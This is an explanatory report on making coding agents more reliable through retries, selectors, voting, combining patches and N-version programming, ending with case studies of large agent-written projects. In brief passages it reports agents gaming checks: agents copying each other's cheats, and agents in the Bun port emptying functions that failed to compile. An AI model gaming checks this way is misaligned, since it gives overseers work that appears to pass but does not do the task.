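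Better information can help even when repetition doesn't. Sunkaraneni and colleagues kept a pool of Qwen3.6-27B's patches fixed and let the model comparing them read the whole repository as well. Its accuracy on pairs with one correct and one wrong patch rose from 54% to 59%, counting a tie as half right, and the final score rose from 67.0% to 69.6%. A runnable check can work better still, or at least take less computation. On the programming puzzles in LiveCodeBench, discarding attempts that failed the public tests gave a score of 75.2%, the same as using the model's comparisons.

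### Retrying until a check passes

With a runnable check, a team doesn't need to compare attempts. It can keep running the agent until one attempt passes. The earlier formula for false passes, m/(p + m), extends to checks that also reject some correct work. Let p still be the chance that an attempt is correct, and suppose the check passes correct work at a rate t and wrong work at a rate f. An attempt is then correct and accepted with probability pt, and m is (1 − p)f, so the share of accepted work that is correct is

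pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

This formula does not include the number of attempts. With more attempts, more tasks end with an accepted result, but for a given p, an accepted result is no more likely to be right.

Suppose the check passes all correct work and 10% of wrong work (t = 1, f = 0.1). Then 81% of accepted work is correct if the model is right 30% of the time, and 98% if it is right 80% of the time. A single unchecked attempt by the stronger model is almost as reliable as any work the weaker model gets through this check.

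Improving the check can close the gap. If the check passed only 1% of wrong work, the weaker model would also reach 98%. Wrongly rejecting correct work lowers the limit too, because the limit depends on the ratio f/t. If the original check also rejected half of all correct work, the weaker model's limit would fall from 81% to 68%.

Agents' own tests are much weaker than the check in this example. Among the command-line agents that Luo and colleagues studied, 32% of first solutions were correct, and the agents accepted just over 90% of their correct solutions and about 39% of their wrong ones. At these rates, if an agent started afresh until a solution passed its own tests, only about 52% of the accepted solutions would be correct.

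*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) demonstrated this limit on the short programming puzzles in HumanEval and MBPP. The study used the puzzles' original tests to check each attempt, and much larger sets of tests to decide which passing solutions were correct. Weaker models wrote more solutions that passed the original tests but failed the larger sets. For several of these models, the share of passing solutions that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's success rate on a single attempt, so no number of retries could have brought them up to GPT-4o's level.

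The models are old, but the argument doesn't depend on their age, only on each retry being a fresh draw.

### When to stop retrying

When tasks vary in difficulty, as they do in practice, extra attempts can make the accepted work less reliable. The agent solves the easy tasks early, so later attempts go mostly to hard ones, where work that passes the check is more likely to be wrong. Suppose an agent is right 80% of the time on half of its tasks and 5% of the time on the other half, and the check again passes all correct work and 10% of wrong work. The table shows the results per 100 tasks. The last two columns are scores, with +1 for each correct result and −1 or −4 for each silent miss.

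| Attempts allowed | Correct results | Silent misses | Net value, miss costs 1 | Net value, miss costs 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.5 | 5.8 | 36.8 | 19.5 |
| 2 | 51.8 | 10.0 | 41.8 | 11.9 |
| 3 | 55.0 | 13.5 | 41.5 | 1.0 |
| No limit | 66.0 | 34.0 | 32.0 | −69.9 |

Unlimited retries produce the most correct results, but also about six times as many silent misses as a single attempt. The agent should stop after two attempts if a silent miss does as much harm as a correct result does good, and after one if it does four times as much harm. These figures ignore the price of running the attempts.

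Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern in four Llama and Code Llama models. When a false pass did four times as much harm as a correct solution did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for every model, even if running the attempts cost nothing. When the harm was great enough, the best number was zero. Repeated failure is a sign that a task is hard, so a team can ease the trade-off by handing the task to a person or a stronger model after a few failures.

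### Scorers trained on past runs

A team can also train a model to choose among the attempts. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2026) trained one, SWE-RM, on runs by Qwen and Claude models that hidden tests had marked as successes or failures. SWE-RM reads the full record of a run, predicts "yes" or "no" on whether it succeeded, and uses the probability of "yes" as the score. It doesn't run any tests. Choosing the top-scoring run from a pool of up to 32 raised Qwen3-Coder-Flash from 51.6% to 62.0% on SWE-bench Verified, and the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max from 67.0% to 74.6%. Flash with selection still scored five points below a single attempt by Max.

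A poor scorer can choose worse as the pool grows, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong run with a mistakenly high score, and one such run is enough to spoil the choice. This sometimes happened with versions trained on fewer than 5,000 runs.

A scorer can also be good at choosing between runs but bad at deciding whether the chosen run is correct. Two early versions improved the results by almost the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 points, but one often gave wrong runs high scores and correct runs low ones. To reject a pool with no correct run, a team needs scores that reliably indicate whether a run is correct, as well as a good ranking.

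In *Before the Rollout Ends*, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested SWE-RM alongside their own selector, with eight attempts per bug. SWE-RM's gains were smaller on newer models.

| How the final attempt is chosen | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 58.6% | 64.5% |
| SWE-RM | 61.6% | 67.6% |
| Yao and colleagues' selector | 67.6% | 71.4% |
| Perfect choice | 76.2% | 78.6% |

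SWE-RM gained about 3 points, out of a possible 18 for Nemotron and 14 for Qwen. It was trained on other models' runs in a different harness, and it had fewer attempts to choose from here. Either difference could explain the smaller gain. A trained scorer may need retraining whenever a team changes its agent.

The newer selector recovered about half of the possible gain. It pauses unfinished attempts, writes scoring criteria for the specific task and continues only the most promising attempts. An attempt scores well if, for example, the agent has reproduced the bug or tested its edit. On Nemotron, a version that paused after 20 exchanges beat every rival selector and used about 15% as many tokens as the best rival.

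Yao and colleagues based the criteria partly on lessons from other SWE-bench tasks whose outcomes they already knew. A team without a record of graded work on similar code would probably gain less.

### Combining parts of several patches

*A Single Patch Is Not Enough* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes PatchFusion, which produces one patch from several attempts without using tests or a model. It groups patches that change the same files and mention similar names, ranks the groups, and picks a representative patch from the best one. It then looks for edits that several patches share, and may rebuild the representative patch from only those edits.

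Six published systems each supplied one patch for every bug in SWE-bench Verified. The best system fixed 396 of the 500 bugs, and 443 were fixed by at least one of the six. Working from these patches, PatchFusion fixed 426, while choosing the patch most similar to the others fixed 403.

In one case, PatchFusion fixed a bug that all six systems had missed. The web framework Django was starting a database's command-line program with an empty set of environment variables instead of passing on the user's own. The fix needed edits in two places. Three of the patches contained the first edit and three the second. PatchFusion combined the two edits, and the result passed the hidden tests. Coverage was zero for this bug, so coverage isn't a strict upper limit when a system can build a new patch from old ones. Such cases are rare, however. Rebuilding patches from shared edits fixed only five bugs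 beyond the 421 that selection had already fixed, though it didn't undo any of those fixes.

When the language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro merged the six patches into a final patch of its own, it fixed 317 bugs, compared with 396 when it chose one of the six. Of its 500 final patches, 96 were too malformed to apply to the code. It also left 126 bugs unfixed although the pool contained a correct patch for them, in 92 cases because it wrote a new patch that failed.

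Agreement between patches is probably more informative when they come from different systems, because a mistake that one model makes repeatedly can look like a consensus. Choosing the most typical patch beat a random choice by 3 points in this pool, while a similar rule gained only 1.6 points among GPT-5.4 nano's eight attempts. Stanford Scaling Intelligence had earlier reached 57.4% by selecting among attempts by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When it applied the same selector to patches from the leading systems of the time, it reached 66.2%, which was better than any of those systems alone.

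### Learning from earlier attempts

Independent attempts make no use of what the agent learned in failed ones. A 2026 method for reusing that work raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 70.9% to 77.6% on SWE-bench Verified, and from 46.9% to 59.1% on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0. After each run, the method summarizes the agent's hypotheses, its progress and what went wrong. A selector compares the summaries in small groups until one is left, and new attempts start with summaries of earlier ones. Strong models can therefore gain from repeated attempts too, so giving a weak model several attempts won't necessarily let it catch up with a strong model that also gets several.

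*SWE-Replay* (2026) restarts the agent from chosen points in its earlier attempts, so it doesn't have to repeat work such as finding the relevant files. On SWE-bench Verified, this method cost up to 17.4% less than independent attempts and improved the results by up to 3.8%.

Agents can also share what they learn while they work. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) reports experiments on 12 tasks where a program can score every attempt, such as making code run as fast as possible. The best attempt is easy to pick on such tasks, but the results of independent agents still levelled off quickly. A team of ten agents scored 10% higher than ten independent agents. Ten teams of ten scored 27% higher than a hundred independent agents, and also beat one large team. Small teams keep some variety between attempts while letting agents build on each other's progress. In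 Vaid's experiments, agents that could read each other's code also copied each other's cheats, so sharing is safer with a check that the agents can't exploit.

All of these methods require extra runs, which can cost more than using a better model. *CliffCompaction* (2026) reports that three attempts by Kimi K2.6 on Terminal-Bench cost about $92, while one run of a stronger model cost $65 and scored higher. Shortening the agent's history reduced the cost of the three attempts to $58.

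### What SWE-bench Verified can still distinguish

Sunkaraneni and colleagues compare GPT-5.4 nano's 76.4% after selection with a published score of 76.4% for Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model. Eight attempts and a selector made up for the difference on this benchmark, but the comparison was not controlled. Opus 4.5 scored 70.9% in the experiment with summaries, so the harness and settings alone can shift its score by more than five points.

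The benchmark also leaves strong models little room to show an advantage. In the six months before OpenAI stopped using it in February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's engineers had found serious flaws in 82 of its 500 tasks, mostly tests that reject correct fixes. The four models in the first table differ by almost 15 points on a single attempt but by less than 5 in coverage, as would be expected if they were all approaching the same limit.

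Those flaws could change the conclusion that selection is nearly solved. GPT-5.4 nano had no accepted patch for 105 tasks, and the selector overlooked a correct patch for another 13, so missing patches accounted for 89% of failures. In the extreme case where all 82 flawed tasks were among those 105, only 23 sound tasks would lack a correct patch, and the share would drop to 64%. The real figure is probably in between, since models sometimes pass flawed tests.

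Memorization also makes the scores harder to interpret. OpenAI tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. A model that has partly memorized a fix might produce it in one attempt out of eight, which would raise coverage on this benchmark but not on a company's private code.

SWE-bench Verified is still useful for comparing selectors on a fixed pool of attempts, because the flawed tests and memorised fixes are the same for every selector. It is much less useful for showing that a small model with eight attempts equals a large one. The large model's advantage should be greatest on tasks the small model never solves, and the benchmark is so close to its limit that it has few sound tasks of that kind left.

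## Do different models make different mistakes?

Repeated attempts by one model tend to fail on the same bugs, so a team might hope to do better by using several different models. Engineers have studied this idea since the 1970s as N-version programming, in which several teams independently write a program from the same specification. All the versions run in parallel on every input, and the system uses the majority output.

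Picking the best of several patches is a single choice made before the code goes into use. N-version programming keeps several versions of a program running and takes a vote on their outputs every time, so a version can stay in service despite its faults as long as the others outvote it. The method needs no tests or reviewer, but a computer must be able to compare the outputs. Writing, running and maintaining several versions was expensive, so the technique stayed confined to a few critical systems. The Airbus A310, for example, had two separate programs for its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if they disagreed. Agents have made extra versions cheap to write, but running and maintaining them still costs several times as much as a single version.

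The benefit depends on the versions failing on different inputs. If each of three versions fails on a share p of all inputs, and their failures are independent, the majority is wrong on a share

3p² − 2p³

Three versions that each fail on one input in 200 would then fail as a group on about one in 13,000.

### Why hard inputs weaken the vote

Versions can fail together even if their authors never communicate. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain this with a function θ(x), the share of all the versions people might write that fail on input x. Two versions picked at random both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the chance that both fail is

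E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is what independence predicts. The second is the variance of θ, which is zero only if every input is equally difficult.

Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, that half of all versions fail on any given hard input, and that no version fails on the rest. Each version then fails on 0.5% of inputs. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together on 0.0025% of inputs. They actually do so on 0.25% (a quarter of the hard ones), 100 times as often. On a hard input, a majority of three is as likely to be wrong as a single version, so adding two versions leaves the failure rate at 0.5%.

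The table varies the share of versions that fail on a hard input. Hard inputs are still 1% of the total.

| Versions failing on a hard input | One version fails on | Three versions, if independent | Three versions, actual | Very many versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10% | 0.0003% | 0.03% | 0% |
| 30% | 0.30% | 0.003% | 0.22% | 0% |
| 50% | 0.50% | 0.0075% | 0.50% | 0.50% |
| 70% | 0.70% | 0.015% | 0.78% | 1.00% |

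Voting helps a lot when only a few versions fail on a hard input. If more than half fail, the majority is usually wrong, and adding versions makes the system worse.

Even mild differences in difficulty between inputs matter when the acceptable failure rate is very low. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, no input causes more than 10% of versions to fail, and an average version fails on one input in 5,000. Getting below one failure in a billion would take five versions if failures were independent, but takes 17 in their model. They had to make up such figures because almost no data existed on how often separately written programs fail together.

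### One missile program, 27 students and 48 agents

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes an experiment in which 27 students at two universities each wrote a version of the same program. The program reads radar points, checks 15 mostly geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a trusted version.

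Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and the published statistics imply that only about 126 such inputs would be expected if the versions failed independently. Eight versions failed together on each of two inputs. One shared mistake was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. Three points on a line can form an angle of either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case.

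Knight and Leveson concluded that the method may be less reliable than the independence formula predicts, not that it is useless. They also warned that their result might not extend to other programs.

Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with the original specification. The study combined five agent systems (Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) and 23 models with three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests.

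| | Students, 1986 | Agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions tested | 27 | 48 |
| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Mean failures per million inputs | 702 | 387 |
| Failures of the worst version | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if independent | about 126 | 115 |

The agents' programs were more reliable than the students', but the specification has been public for decades, so solutions to it may have been in the models' training data. The agents' programs still failed together almost four times as often as they would have if their failures were independent. This ratio understates the overlap because one very unreliable version raises the expected number of coincident failures. The 13 Pascal programs, which did not include that version, had 419 coincident failures, compared with about 3 expected under independence.

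Most of the overlap came from one geometric mistake. Two of the launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, so the program has to find the smallest circle that contains them. Many versions instead computed the circumcircle, the circle that passes through all three points. The circumcircle can be much larger when the points are almost in a line. For example, the points (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 0.1) fit inside a circle of radius 1, but their circumcircle has a radius of about 5.

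Ron and colleagues then formed all 17,296 possible groups of three versions and took the majority output of each. The mean number of failures fell from 387 to 131, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single versions. They call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

Much of the fall in mean failures comes from the one bad version, which failed more often than the other 47 combined. Without it, the mean for single versions is about 173. The mean for groups barely changes, because the other two versions in its group usually outvote it. Voting therefore reduced failures by roughly a quarter among the other 47 versions, compared with two-thirds when the bad version is included.

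Voting did little to reduce failures from the circle mistake. The published counts imply that 18 of the 48 versions failed on the same 419 inputs. On those inputs, a version picked at random is wrong 37.5% of the time and a majority of three is wrong 31% of the time, which is similar to the second row of the table of hard inputs. This mistake accounts for almost all of the 131 failures that remain after voting.

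Stopping when the versions disagree, as the A310 did, would have caught more mistakes than voting. All three versions contain the circle mistake in only 816 of the groups, or about 5%. In the other groups with the mistake, at least one version gives a different answer, which could alert a person or stop the system. When a program can stop, this is safer than voting, but it doesn't help a program that must always produce an answer.

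Choosing a better agent would have worked too. Eleven of the 15 programs written with Codex passed the acceptance tests, and none of the 11 failed on any of the million inputs. Nobody could have known beforehand that Codex would do this well, and it might not do as well on another specification.

### Twelve models on 224 problems

We can't tell from a single program how typical this overlap is. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt. They left out problems that nearly every model solved or failed. They also discarded programs that failed three basic tests, then simulated votes among three or five of the rest.

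Voting among five versions raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, where a group counts as correct only if its majority passes every test for the problem. This was 44% of the gain that Nogueira and colleagues calculated for versions that fail independently, which suggests that independent versions would have reached about 0.95.

| How the group was made up | Share of the possible gain, three versions | Five versions |
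|---|---|---|
| All from one model | 27% | 24% |
| From different models | 44% | 44% |
| All in one language | 37% | 37% |
| In different languages | 44% | 44% |
| All from one prompt style | 41% | 42% |
| From different prompt styles | 44% | 44% |

The figures for mixed groups are identical because almost any randomly chosen group mixes models, languages and prompts. Groups that keep one of the three fixed are more informative. Using a single model reduces the gain most, using a single language reduces it somewhat, and using a single style of prompt hardly reduces it. Asking the same model to be more creative is therefore a poor substitute for using another model.

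No combination of models beat the best single model. The strongest pair, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, reached a reliability of 0.97, while GPT-OSS alone reached 0.98. Weaker partners can outvote a strong version when it is right, even if failures are independent. Suppose a version is right 98% of the time, which is odds of 49 to 1. Adding two partners that are as reliable as each other and taking a majority vote improves the result only if each partner's odds of being right are better than the square root of 49, or 7 to 1, which means being right more than 87.5% of the time. Partners below that threshold make the result worse. If the versions tend to fail together, the partners must be even more reliable.

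Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs to find out why they failed. Programs that failed different tests often contained the same mistake. On one problem, which asks whether values on a grid are connected, 34 faulty programs showed 16 different patterns of failure, but most of the programs failed because they checked only totals, such as the size of the grid, and ignored how the values were arranged. A team that judges diversity by which tests each version fails could therefore overestimate it.

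The study included no frontier models, but its stronger models shared fewer failures with other models, which suggests that mixing today's best models might achieve more. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the opposite on general benchmarks, where accurate models' errors matched more often than those of weak models. When two models were both wrong, their answers matched 42% of the time on one set of results and 60% on another, about double the rate expected by chance or more. The two studies measure different things, and a strong model may avoid the careless mistakes that weak programs share but still choose the same tempting wrong option as other models on a multiple-choice question.

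### Other languages and human partners

Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) report more favorable results in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*. For three old contest problems, they compared thousands of programs that people had written before language models existed with thousands from 14 models. They paired the programs and counted a failure only when both programs in a pair failed on the same input. This measure suits a safety system in which either program can trigger a shutdown, but it is more lenient than a majority vote, which can fail even when one version is right.

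One example of hard inputs comes from a problem that gives two whole numbers and asks for the longest sequence that a certain rule produces from any starting number between them. About 43% of the human programs failed on 3,725 of the 5,000 test inputs. The first number is larger than the second on exactly that many inputs, so these programmers presumably assumed that the smaller number would come first. A majority vote among three human programs would still be wrong on about 40% of those inputs. Programs from commercial models failed on them only about 2.5% of the time.

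Mixing languages helped far more in a study by Almeida and colleagues than in the one by Nogueira and colleagues, which used the same problem. Almeida and colleagues selected model-written C++ and Java programs that failed on one input in 20,000 on average. Pairing a C++ program with a Java program cut failures by a factor of 44,378, compared with 4,790 for pairs drawn from a pool of all languages. If programs failed independently, pairing them would cut failures by a factor of 20,000, so the mixed pairs did better than independent ones would.

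That result is probably a poor guide to other programs. Almost every program in such a reliable pool is perfect, so the factor depends on the few faults that remain. Almeida and colleagues warn that a single kind of fault can dominate at this level of reliability and inflate the gain. In the missile experiment, changing the language often made no difference. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both failed on some input, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

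Pairing a human-written program with a model-written one gave the best results in most comparisons. On a problem about divisibility, with programs that failed on one in 100,000 inputs on average, these mixed pairs cut failures by a factor of 407, compared with 212 for two human programs and 119 for two model programs. If the programs had failed independently, the factor would have been 100,000, so the mixed pairs failed together about 246 times as often as independent programs would. The human programs predate AI assistance, and code that programmers write with a model's help today may fail less independently of a model's code.

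### Tasks that defeat every model

Teams often can't vote on outputs, because most coding work isn't a small function with one exact output. Different models can still help if they fail on different tasks, because a team can retry one model's failed tasks with another.

Cuadron and Gupta ran ten models on BOBA, a benchmark of 280 chains of 20 requests each. All ten failed the same 16% of the chains (about 45) on the first attempt, and all ten completed another 16%. If each model had an independent 50% chance of completing each chain, all ten would fail together on only one chain in 1,024, or fewer than one of the 280. Cuadron and Gupta write that a stronger model clears more of the difficult requests, "not different ones". Four models also failed at largely the same requests under three other harnesses.

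Hidden tests that check for more than the specification requires would also make all ten models fail, and about one in six of BOBA's failed requests may involve such a test. These tests could explain some of the chains that no model completed, but they could not explain the 16% that all ten completed.

*Multi-step SWE* has an even larger group of tasks that no model solved. They make up 38 of its 69 tasks, including 16 of the 20 in which the agent builds a system and then changes it release by release. Adding another current model to the pool would not help with these tasks.

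The results in *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) are more encouraging. Four of the models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 and two versions of DeepSeek V4) each completed 43 of 61 tasks, and together they completed 51. Every model in the study failed the same nine tasks, so each of these four had nine other failures, on tasks that at least one model completed. Two of the four typically shared three of those nine other failures, which is 20% of the 15 such tasks that one or both failed. Chance alone would produce between one and two shared failures.

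Excluding the hopeless tasks, these models' failures were only somewhat more alike than chance would make them. But results vary by chance from run to run, so two attempts by the same model would also fail on partly different tasks. Without repeated attempts by each model, nobody can say how much of the gain from 43 to 51 comes from using different models. To realise that gain, a team would also need a way to pick out the correct result.

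Choosing the most popular answer works poorly when models tend to make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested this on legal questions. The majority answer from 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 answered correctly. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Coding tasks may differ, but the circle mistake followed the same pattern.

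Shared tests can also make versions more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a trade-off in which debugging makes each version more reliable but may reduce the differences between them. If all the versions must pass the same tests, the faults left in all of them are ones those tests miss. For this reason, Knight and Leveson gave each student's program a different set of acceptance tests. Teams that want diverse versions should also keep their agents from reading each other's work, since agents copy their teammates' shortcuts.

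### A million steps without an error

Voting worked very well in one experiment, where the steps were tiny and the model's mistakes were close to random. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1-mini, a small, cheap model, solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

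In each call, the model received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the resulting position. The system collected answers for each move until one was three votes ahead of any other. It discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, since these suggested that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. The system completed the puzzle without a wrong move.

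A small lead is enough because its effect multiplies with each vote. Suppose an answer is right with probability p, that all wrong answers are identical (the worst case), and that the system stops when one answer leads by k votes. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead, and swap every right vote for a wrong one and the reverse. The swapped sequence ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The original has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as its mirror image. This holds for every possible sequence, so the odds that the right answer wins are

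(p/(1 − p))^k

If p is 99.9%, the odds for one vote are 999 to 1. A lead of three votes raises them to about a billion to one.

When errors are this rare, the chance of a mistake somewhere in s steps is close to s × ((1 − p)/p)^k. To keep it below a small target δ, the lead must satisfy

k ≥ ln(s/δ) / ln(p/(1 − p))

The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so making a job ten times longer adds the same amount to the lead, however long the job already is. The table gives the lead needed for a 90% chance of finishing without an error.

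| Chance that one answer is right | 1,000 steps | 1 million steps | 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| 99% | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 99.9% | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Without voting, a model that is right 99.9% of the time would have about a 37% chance of finishing 1,000 steps and practically no chance of finishing a million. Voting lets it finish with only a few times as many calls. Meyerson and colleagues present voting as an alternative to building more capable models, and they estimated that using a small model with votes on this puzzle would cost thousands of dollars less than using the more expensive models they considered.

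The calculation assumes that the right answer is the model's most likely one at every step. Suppose the model's most likely answer is wrong on one step in 100,000. A million-step job would contain about ten such steps, and requiring a larger lead in the vote would make the wrong answer more certain to win each of them. The puzzle seems to have had no such steps. When the researchers ran the model twice on 10,000 sampled steps, it never got the same step wrong both times, though one step in the full run needed 18 rounds of voting.

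Ordinary software work seldom has such steps. Voting on a bug fix would run into the same problem as the circle mistake, because a model that has misread a request will tend to misread it again. In the experiment on choosing among GPT-5.4 nano's patches, adding votes beyond three per pair made no difference.

The voting system also has to recognise when two answers are the same. A given move in the puzzle has only one written form, but two correct functions can look completely different. The system could instead compare what the functions do on test inputs, but someone would have to choose those inputs, and the vote would not check how the functions behave on any others.

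The steps must be small as well. Meyerson and colleagues show that the expected cost grows exponentially with the number of moves each vote covers, because two long answers rarely agree on every move. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, the job costs about 2.7 times as much when the model is asked for 100 moves at once, and about 23,000 times as much when it is asked for 1,000.

Finally, the researchers gave the model the strategy and decided in advance that each step would be a single move. In programming, working out the steps is much of the job, and carrying out every step correctly doesn't fix a wrong plan. A coding agent also wouldn't need a million votes for this puzzle, since a short program can generate every move, as Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge. The method might suit long mechanical jobs that can't be reduced to a program, such as converting thousands of records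 under rules that need some interpretation, if each record has one correct result in a fixed format.

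## What do large projects written mostly by agents show?

A typical chain in BOBA or feature in FeatureArc changes roughly 1,500 lines. During 2026, several builders published accounts of agents writing programs roughly 70 to 700 times that size. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an experiment at Anthropic in which agents wrote a compiler, the program that turns C code into instructions for a processor. Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) recounts how agents translated Bun, a popular program for running JavaScript, from the language Zig into Rust. Toub's *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026) describes how GitHub's agents translated the harness behind its Copilot products into Rust. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* explains how Cursor, which makes coding tools, had agents write a web browser from scratch.

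| | C compiler | Bun | Copilot runtime | Cursor's browser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code written | 100,000 lines | About 780,000 lines, from 535,496 of Zig | Over 800,000 lines, from TypeScript | Over 1 million lines |
| Time | Two weeks | 11 days | 14.5 weeks | Close to a week |
| Cost of the models | Just under $20,000 | About $165,000 | About $120,000 | Not published |
| People | One, who built the tests and harness | One, who watched the agents and changed their instructions | One in the lead, with teammates reviewing | One, who could only start or stop a run |
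| What defined correct | Existing test suites and the GCC compiler | The original's tests and source code | Automated tests, with the original still in service | Web standards, screenshots and the Rust compiler |

*GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) is the source for GitHub's time and cost. The three known costs are 15 to 21 cents per line of code. They exclude people's time and, in Bun's case, apparently also the machines that ran the tests.

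### A compiler tested against another compiler

Carlini gave 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 a shared project and no leader. Each agent claimed a task by writing a small file, completed the task and merged the result, and then a new session started on the next task. Carlini did not intervene in the coding and spent most of the effort finding good compiler test suites, writing scripts that build well-known open-source programs, and adding tests whenever the agents made a new kind of mistake. Carlini argues that agents work towards whatever the tests measure, so they will solve the wrong problem unless the tests are nearly perfect.

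A test suite has hundreds of independent cases, so each agent could take a different failing one. This stopped working when the agents reached the Linux kernel, because building it is one giant task. All 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes.

Carlini got the agents working separately again by using GCC, an established C compiler, as a trusted reference. A script compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the new compiler had handled its share correctly. If it didn't, the script recompiled some of those files with GCC and tested the kernel again. Halving the set of possible files each time would find one faulty file among 1,000 in about ten builds. This let each agent work on a different bug in different files. Some bugs appeared only when two particular files were compiled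 together, and finding those pairs took a further search.

The finished compiler builds a bootable Linux for three processor families and passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites, but it still fails on some projects. Its assembler and linker, which produce the final executable, were buggy enough that Carlini used GCC's for the demonstration. The programs it produces are less efficient than those GCC produces with all optimisations switched off.

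The agents' most informative failure was in compiling the code that starts Linux on x86 processors. Linux limits this code to 32 kilobytes, but their compiler's output was more than 60, so the compiler hands that part to GCC. Anyone can check the size exactly in a second, but the agents never met the limit. In the formula for a checked step, this is a catch rate of one multiplied by a repair rate of zero. Late in the project, new features also began to break old ones so often that Carlini added an automatic gate to block such changes. Such a gate protects what already works, but the agent still has to find a way to add the feature.

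Carlini had given earlier Claude models the same project. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project, and Opus 4.6 produced one that could. GCC and its tests were available throughout, so much of the improvement probably came from the stronger model, although Carlini may also have improved the harness between attempts. Opus 4.5's result also shows that passing large test suites doesn't guarantee that a compiler will work on real software.

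### Porting Bun

Sumner, who created Bun, wanted to eliminate a class of memory bugs that Zig allows and Rust's compiler mostly rejects. Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, and Sumner used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the work. The plan was to translate the code mechanically from Zig to Rust, keeping its original structure so that anyone could compare the old and new code side by side, and to leave improvements for later.

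Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how each Zig pattern should look in Rust. Claude wrote the answers into a guide, and other agents listed how long each piece of data has to stay in memory. After a trial on three files, the agents moved on to all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the translation, two others looked for errors in it, and a fourth applied the corrections. About 64 agents ran at once at the busiest times.

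For most of the 11 days, Sumner read the agents' output and changed their instructions when something went wrong, instead of correcting the code by hand. For example, when told to get everything to compile, the agents emptied the functions that caused errors. Sumner then told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and the agents stopped doing this within a few hours.

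Bun's tests are written in TypeScript and don't depend on the language Bun is written in, so they apply to both versions. On Linux they make 1.39 million assertions, each of which compares a result with the expected one. Two days after the first full test run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the port once every test passed on all six platforms, after confirming that the tests were running and that the agents had not skipped or deleted any.

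The port still introduced 19 known regressions, which surfaced after the merge and before any numbered release. Bun's team had fixed all of them by 8 July 2026, when the Rust version was available only as a preview or inside other products.

Most of them came from code that looks the same in the two languages but behaves differently. An assertion is a line of code that states something that should be true at that point. Zig always runs the code inside an assertion, but the Rust version the agents chose is removed from release builds, along with the code inside it. One such line also added a file to the list that Bun uses to refresh a web page after an edit. The refresh worked in debug builds but broke for some projects in release builds. The two lines look equivalent side by side, so an author and a reviewer are both likely to miss this kind of mistake.

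Another regression came from an agent's placeholder value. The agent had set the size of a storage block to 64, with a comment that a later phase would fill in the real value, 2,048. The placeholder cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Real projects reached that limit, and reaching it also triggered an off-by-one error that the agents had copied from the Zig code.

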